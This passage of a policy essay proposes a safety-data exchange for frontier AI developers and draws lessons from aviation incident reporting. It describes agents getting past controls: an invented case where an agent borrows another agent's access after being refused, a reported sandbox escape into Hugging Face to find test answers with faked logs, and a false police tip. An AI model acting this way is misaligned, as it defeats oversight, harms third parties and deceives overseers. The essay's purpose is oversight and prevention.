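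### Attackers can use a leaked flaw

NASA can publish a pilot's report about a hazard such as a mountain so that every airline, however small, can learn from it, and publication does not make the hazard worse. But criminals can use a published jailbreak, so an AI developer that published a working method for getting virus-making instructions from a chatbot might cause the harm it wanted to prevent.

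*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* also points out that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each member of an exchange independently had a 2% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% with six members and 33% with 20. Adding members protects the sender's identity but makes an attacker more likely to obtain the flaw.

Computer security experts have faced this problem for decades. They usually tell the maker of a faulty program first and publish the details after the maker has had time to repair it. This approach suits a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but it does not work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair the copies people already have. The developer of an open-weight model can still describe the type of flaw widely and give the exact prompts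 that trigger it only to those who need them.

A company can also use the danger of leaks as an excuse for secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, suggests that AI companies may keep some safety research private to look like the only safe developer or to get ahead of future laws, which it calls "safety hoarding". The essay is openly speculative and concedes that ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most unpublished work. It also accepts that companies should keep working jailbreaks private. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding research for good reason or for its own advantage, a problem that aviation seldom has.

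### Regulators can demand reports but offer few rewards

AI regulators have little to offer that compares with the FDA's acceptance of a kidney test or the FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report. A developer generally does not need a licence to release a model in the United States, so no agency can make approval easier for companies that share safety data.

Some regulators can compel developers to report. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and those who don't can be fined. Sidhu and colleagues list the act's deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice also committed signatories to reconstructing the chain of events and looking for the root cause. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in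 imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's final law uses California's definition of an incident.

The US government has asked for promises instead. Duball reports that the United States would keep letting the companies regulate themselves after the September accord, which officials called "morally binding". International pledges are not much stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised to include ways to shut down their systems, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the agreement lacked means of enforcement.

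AI also has no independent accident investigator like the NTSB. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that public databases of AI incidents cover many industries and lack such investigators. *Beyond Training* argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

This gap matters less for an exchange of near misses. Airlines joined ASIAS voluntarily, and the forum argues that near misses are better suited to voluntary channels because few meet the threshold for a formal report. Its members would benefit from having fewer legal duties, but the experience of ASRS and ASAP supports the argument. The argument is weaker for companies that decline to share anything. The FAA can inspect an airline regardless of what the airline tells ASIAS, while in most places a government can only ask an AI company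 about its near misses.

### Whether a company gains from a rival's failure

Frightened passengers may stop flying altogether, which hurts every airline. An AI company might instead expect to gain customers who are frightened away from a rival. Sandhaus and colleagues found that employees of self-driving car companies saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that business customers in particular may pay more for a model they consider safe.

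Spending data from 2026 show that customers can switch quickly. Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, by 41% to 39%, and led by nearly 44% to nearly 40% in July. OpenAI then began to grow faster. Ramp's economist attributed this to OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the rules on storing Fable 5 users' data. The figures cover more than 70,000 US companies (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*), but they over-represent technology firms and leave out many large businesses.

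A developer could therefore profit from a rival's failure, but these figures do not show that any has, since the economist mentioned quality, price and data storage rather than safety. Customers may also find it hard to choose by safety, because they can't easily tell which model is less likely to cause a rare disaster, though they can tell within an hour which writes better code. If one model causes a disaster, they may reasonably wonder whether the others would have done the same.

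Political events in 2026 support both views. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, feared rules that would entrench the largest companies. A bad accident involving an open-weight model would strengthen the two companies' case.

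By September, public concern had spread to the whole industry. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) presents the three companies' joint work as a response to growing concern about AI. The following month, Hiscott and Hendrycks described Team Human, a new movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would restrict careful developers as well as careless ones.

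The AI companies' position may therefore be closer to the airlines' than it looks. If they too lose from a rival's large disaster but can gain from its small accidents, they have a strong reason to warn one another about catastrophic dangers and a weak one to share everyday failures. That would fit the narrow list of dangers in the forum's agreement. Researchers have used share prices to test for this pattern among airlines, but as of August they could not yet do the same for AI companies because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

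### American and Chinese developers have no common body

Nearly every country belongs to ICAO, so an airline in Beijing and an airline in Chicago work under many of the same international standards. AI has no equivalent body. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, and no known exchange connects developers in China with those in the United States.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains why governments might want to limit cooperation with rivals on AI safety. Safety research can make models more capable, so a country that is ahead may fear helping its rival catch up. Joint work can also expose secrets. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's computer networks to estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do.

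ICAO also began without the Soviet Union, which joined in 1970, 26 years after governments signed the founding treaty. ASIAS is largely an American programme, which shows that a national exchange can be useful by itself. An American exchange for AI could start without China, and the two countries could begin by sharing tests for dangers that worry them both, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons. But a Chinese developer that never hears about a flaw cannot fix it, and people anywhere may download its models.

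### Older exchanges also began with distrust

Some of these objections would once have applied to drugs and aviation. The FAA's first reporting programme reportedly received no reports for six months, the legal protections for flight recordings took about ten years, and half of the eTOX companies had contributed nothing after three years. By comparison, the forum's members exchanged jailbreaks within a year of signing their agreement.

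This history is a good reason not to write off an AI exchange after a few disappointing years. It is less useful for predicting success, because people study only the exchanges that survived. Self-driving cars are a counterexample. Their makers have tools for sharing data, and the benefits are obvious, yet Sandhaus and colleagues found that the companies still lacked a reason to share. The older exchanges also had time to earn trust. If an AI exchange took ten years to settle its legal protections, it would probably then be dealing with models very different from those it was designed for.

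### Which differences good design can remove

The table ranks the differences from the easiest to the hardest to remove by changing the rules of an exchange:

| Difference | How far design can help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Results reveal a model's strength | Mostly | Warnings that make no sense without the score |
| Attackers can use leaked flaws | Mostly | Leaks by members, and open-weight models already downloaded |
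| Six members are easy to identify | Partly | Incidents so unusual that only one company fits |
| Systems differ and change quickly | Partly | Little evidence about the newest models |
| Companies may gain from a rival's failure | A little | The temptation to keep useful safety knowledge private |
| Regulators offer few rewards | Hardly | The need for new laws or policies |
| No body includes both the US and China | Hardly | The need for an agreement between governments |

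Commercial rivalry is a greater threat to sharing than the differences at the bottom of the table. American developers can exchange warnings without a treaty, and near-miss programmes can work without much compulsion, but rivalry affects every decision to share. A developer that discovers an inexpensive way to stop its agents from deceiving people could make all AI safer by sharing it, but if it kept the method secret, it could sell the only agents that customers trust.

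## Building a safety data exchange for frontier AI

A first exchange should collect near misses involving agents and leave out developers' most valuable secrets. A developer may keep its best safety invention to itself, but it loses little by telling competitors how one of its agents got past a control. Several developers have had agents do this, and none of them sells a fix. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all got into other organisations' computers without permission.

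### What to share and with whom

The table sorts safety information by how much it would help other developers and how much it would tell them about the sender.

| Information | Safety value | What a competitor learns | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | High | Little, without the model's name and scores | A custodian in full, developers and a regulator without names, the public in summary |
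| Safeguard flaws, such as jailbreaks | High and urgent | Almost nothing | All developers at once, and the public in general terms after the repair |
| Test methods | High | Some, if the test shows how to bring out an ability | All developers, and the public unless attackers could use them |
| Test results for released models | Moderate | Little, since customers can run tests too | The public |
| Test results for unreleased models | High | How strong the next product is | The custodian and the regulator |
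| Monitoring failure rates | High | Little about the product, but a lot about a weakness | The custodian, which gives developers and the regulator pooled figures |
| Safety training methods that work | Potentially very high | Something worth copying | Nobody, unless the developer chooses |

The approach in the last row has a drawback, but forcing companies to give such methods away would probably drive them out of a voluntary exchange.

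Methods that backfire are easier to share than methods that work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni mentions that Korbak worked at OpenAI on why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in one class of its models. A developer that finds such a cause could tell the others which training step to avoid and still keep its successful methods private.

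### Six choices and what each costs

| Step | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared question | How do agents get past the limits on their tasks? | The exchange ignores everyday failures, such as bad medical advice |
| Who reports | Every member must contribute, and staff can also go directly to the custodian | Companies lose some control over what outsiders hear |
| Format | A short form that requires the date, model version and amount of use | Engineers spend time on events that did no harm |
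| Custodian | A non-profit that neither sells models nor punishes developers | Somebody has to pay for it without controlling it |
| Competition law | The custodian removes scores and launch dates, and each member decides alone how to respond | Some warnings become vague |
| Action | Each member replies within 30 days that it has fixed the problem, does not have it, or accepts the risk | The replies could become evidence in a lawsuit |

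The hardest decision is who should hold the data. The FMF already has an agreement and a working channel, so it should keep passing on jailbreaks, where speed matters more than analysis. But, like IATA, it depends on the industry, which makes its reassurances harder to believe. METR has handled confidential information from four developers, but it also publishes judgements about them, so engineers may hesitate to tell it about their mistakes. A government agency might have to release its files to journalists, which is one reason the airlines gave their recordings to MITRE.

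A new non-profit could avoid most of these problems if it had public funding and developers held a minority of its board seats. Setting it up would take time. The FMF needed about a year to negotiate an agreement even among its existing members.

### One near miss, field by field

The exchange could use definitions that three US agencies responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity (NIST, NSA and CISA) published in October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task, although neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. A "near-miss" creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Both definitions apply during development and testing as well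 as in use.

In this invented near miss, a developer asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. In the table, "members" means the custodian, all member developers and the regulator, and "everyone" means the members and the public.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Person reporting | An engineer's name and phone number | Custodian, which deletes them after its last question |
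| Developer | Company C | Custodian |
| Model and version | Unreleased coding model, build 7 | Custodian |
| Type of system | Coding agent that works with other agents | Everyone |
| Stage | Internal use before release | Everyone |
| Date | 9 March 2027 | Custodian; the others see "early 2027" |
| Authorised task | Repair failing tests in a practice copy of a billing program | Members |
| What the agent did | The practice database stopped responding, so the agent asked for access to the live one. An access rule refused. It then asked a second agent, which had access, to copy customers' records. | Members; the public sees "tried to reach live data through another agent" |
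| Instruction from a user or attacker | None | Everyone |
| What stopped it | A monitor flagged the second request, and an engineer shut down both agents | Members |
| Time until detection | 11 minutes | Members |
| Weakness in the controls | No rule stopped one agent from borrowing another's access | Members |
| Actual harm | None | Everyone |
| Worst plausible result | Exposure of customers' billing records | Everyone |
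| Amount of use | 30,000 similar tasks in the previous month | Custodian, which releases only pooled totals |
| Repair | Agents can no longer pass on requests for access | Members |
| Retest | No repeat in 300 attempts | Members |
| Full activity logs | In storage that the agents cannot alter | Company C; the custodian may inspect them there |
| Score on hacking tests | Left off the form | Nobody outside Company C |

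If the second agent had copied the records, the event would probably have been a control incident, even though nobody outside the company was affected. If a hidden instruction on a web page had caused the first agent's behaviour, the event would belong with the jailbreaks, because an attacker would have directed the agent.

The other developers can now check whether their own agents can borrow access from one another. They don't need Company C's name to do this, although some may guess it because the exchange has so few members. They should also read the retest cautiously, because by the rule of three, 300 attempts without a repeat are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

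The regulator does not learn the company's name either, because engineers may be as wary of the regulator as pilots were of the FAA. The most serious events therefore need a separate report that names the company.

### What the rules missed in the Hugging Face breach

The largest public failure so far shows how little the current rules require. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters off. The agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

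At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law, SB 53. The law mainly covers events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. It also covers some dangerous deception by models, but not during safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

| | California | New York | European Union |
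|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Death, injury, catastrophe or certain deception outside a test | Same definition | Serious harm |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Hugging Face breach | No report required, according to the state | The law was not yet in force, but probably none | OpenAI notified the authorities |

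New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not apply to the reports. That helps developers report candidly, but other developers won't learn anything from a report unless the state passes on its lessons. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

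No general federal duty filled the gap. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in a test if the behaviour harms no consumers, leaks no data and does not affect investors.

The White House's AI task force has since gone further. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The three agencies' guidance, published the day after that appointment, also creates channels for reporting near misses, but developers don't have to follow it.

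The think tank GovAI published seven recommendations in September. Each addresses a weakness that was visible in the Hugging Face case:

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, before the breach |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The breach began in an internal test |
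| Require independent investigations of serious events | Outsiders investigated only because OpenAI let them in |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The agents faked parts of their own activity logs |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | California's attorney general announced an investigation |
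| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | Neither California nor the EU required OpenAI to tell other developers what it had learned |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* rightly treats investigation and reporting as separate problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the breach over only 18 days. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Their report could therefore explain more about what the agents did than about why OpenAI failed to stop them. The custodian would need the right to ask about both.

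*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats SB 53 as a first step, which seems fair, but a law meant to produce evidence about AI risk has a serious gap if it misses a breach like this one.

Singapore has proposed that governments exchange reports of AI incidents. On 28 October, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that interested countries should try out a shared set of incident categories and a secure way to exchange reports. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also run into serious failures.

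A small pilot makes sense, because pooling a few hundred real reports would quickly show where countries' definitions conflict. It would also bring in evidence that no developer has, from hospitals, banks and government offices. But governments can pass on only what they receive, so the pilot would still depend on developers to report near misses inside their own laboratories.

### Whether the law should require near-miss reports

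A company that voluntarily reports its near misses looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet. Compulsory reporting would remove that disadvantage and cover companies that refuse to join an exchange. But GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies themselves, even though several places already had reporting laws.

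The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It warns that broad legal definitions would bury serious events under trivial ones, and that short deadlines would force companies to guess at causes. Hoefer notes that a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, would also be useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

The definition largely determines whether the number of reports becomes a problem. Suppose that developers' agents complete 10 million tasks a month and that an analyst needs an hour for each report:

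| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that count | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reports a month | 10,000 | 100 |
| Full-time analysts needed, at 160 hours a month | 63 | Fewer than 1 |

NASA now receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month, so with enough money an exchange could handle even the number of reports the broad definition would produce. But a new exchange would do better to start with the narrow definition.

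The two sides disagree less if the law separates the facts of an event from the explanation. The law could require a short report within three days whenever an agent escapes a test environment, enters someone else's system or disables its monitoring, even if it does no harm. The company would identify itself and describe the event without guessing at its cause. The custodian would collect the fuller account later, in confidence, along with any reports of lesser near misses that companies volunteer.

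Sharing with the custodian should not create a legal duty, as the forum argues, or remove an existing one. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the break-in should trigger the developer's duty to report, whatever the developer has told its competitors. Lawmakers could also bar plaintiffs from using the confidential account in court but still let them use the original logs. That bar would make it harder for some victims to prove negligence.

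Another problem is that California's reporting period starts only when the company discovers the event. Hoefer describes a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. In such a case, a company could meet a 15-day deadline and still leave the victim uninformed for more than two months. The form therefore needs the dates of both the event and its detection, and the custodian should publish the typical gap between them.

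### Protecting staff who share

An exchange also depends on engineers willing to talk to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Korbak replied that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. He had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes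 OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss an employee's conduct. But Korbak and colleagues also make an argument that matters whichever account is right: if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, everyone else has to guess what is allowed, and cautious engineers will share nothing.

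The remedy is to define what staff may disclose before anyone shares anything, and the form in the example could serve as the list. A named manager would have two working days to approve a report or object in writing, and the company could not punish anyone for sending an approved report. If the manager objected, the engineer could ask the custodian to rule on the disputed fields. As in ASAP, protection would not cover deliberate falsification or crime. It would not cover an engineer who sent a competitor the model itself.

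California's law offers only part of this. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law's disclosure rules. That channel would still leave unclear what an engineer may tell METR or another developer. Critics also consider the law's whistleblower protections too weak. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that late changes weakened those protections and cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

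### What companies can publish themselves

A developer can also publish its failures without waiting for an exchange. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment, and released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Fortune reported that it had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

Public reports reach developers that the FMF excludes, and outside researchers can challenge the reports' findings. They also suit companies that have already fixed a flaw. However, most of the events were reported months after they happened. Readers also can't use the number of published cases to compare companies' safety, because a developer with 19 cases may be less safe than one with none, or it may look harder for problems and disclose more of them.

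Publication therefore works best as the last step. The custodian would warn members within days, each member would fix its systems, and the company would then publish a general account. If the company did not publish within six months, the custodian could publish an anonymous account.

### Judging the exchange after one year

The number of reports is as poor a measure of success here as it is for ASAP. An auditor could instead search a random sample of each member's agent logs for near misses and check how many had reached the custodian:

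reporting rate = near misses in the sample that the custodian received ÷ all near misses in the sample

Suppose the auditor finds 20 near misses and the custodian has received reports of eight of them. The reporting rate is 40%, so if the custodian has 50 reports in total, the true number of near misses is probably closer to 125. With only 20 cases, the real rate could be from about 19% to 64%. With 200 cases and the same result, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%. The audit would miss anything that agents had erased from the logs, so agents must not be able to alter them.

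| Measure after one year | Sign that the exchange works | Sign that it exists for show |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Every member has reported failures of its own | Members mostly report attacks and copying by outsiders |
| Reporting rate | An auditor has measured it, and members are trying to raise it | Nobody has checked the logs |
| Speed | Half of all warnings go out within a week of detection | Members learn of failures from the news |
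| Repairs | The custodian retests a sample and finds that most fixes work | Members only state that the information was useful |
| New knowledge | Pooled reports reveal a pattern that no member had noticed alone | The custodian only forwards individual reports |
| Staff | Some reports come directly from engineers, and nobody has lost a job over an approved one | Every report comes from the legal department |
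| Public account | The custodian publishes counts, delays and audit results | It publishes general claims of progress |

An exchange can have one bad result without being a sham. A small developer may have had no near misses in its first year, and members may need several months to connect their monitoring systems to the form. The custodian should be more concerned if the same members fail on contributions, repairs and access to their logs, because members largely control those.

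Some companies may also join mainly to tell lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. Lawmakers can test that argument by asking for the audit results and one example of a product that a member delayed or changed because of another member's warning. If investigators found after a serious breach that one member had recorded the same failure months earlier and the others had never heard of it, that would be the strongest evidence against the exchange.
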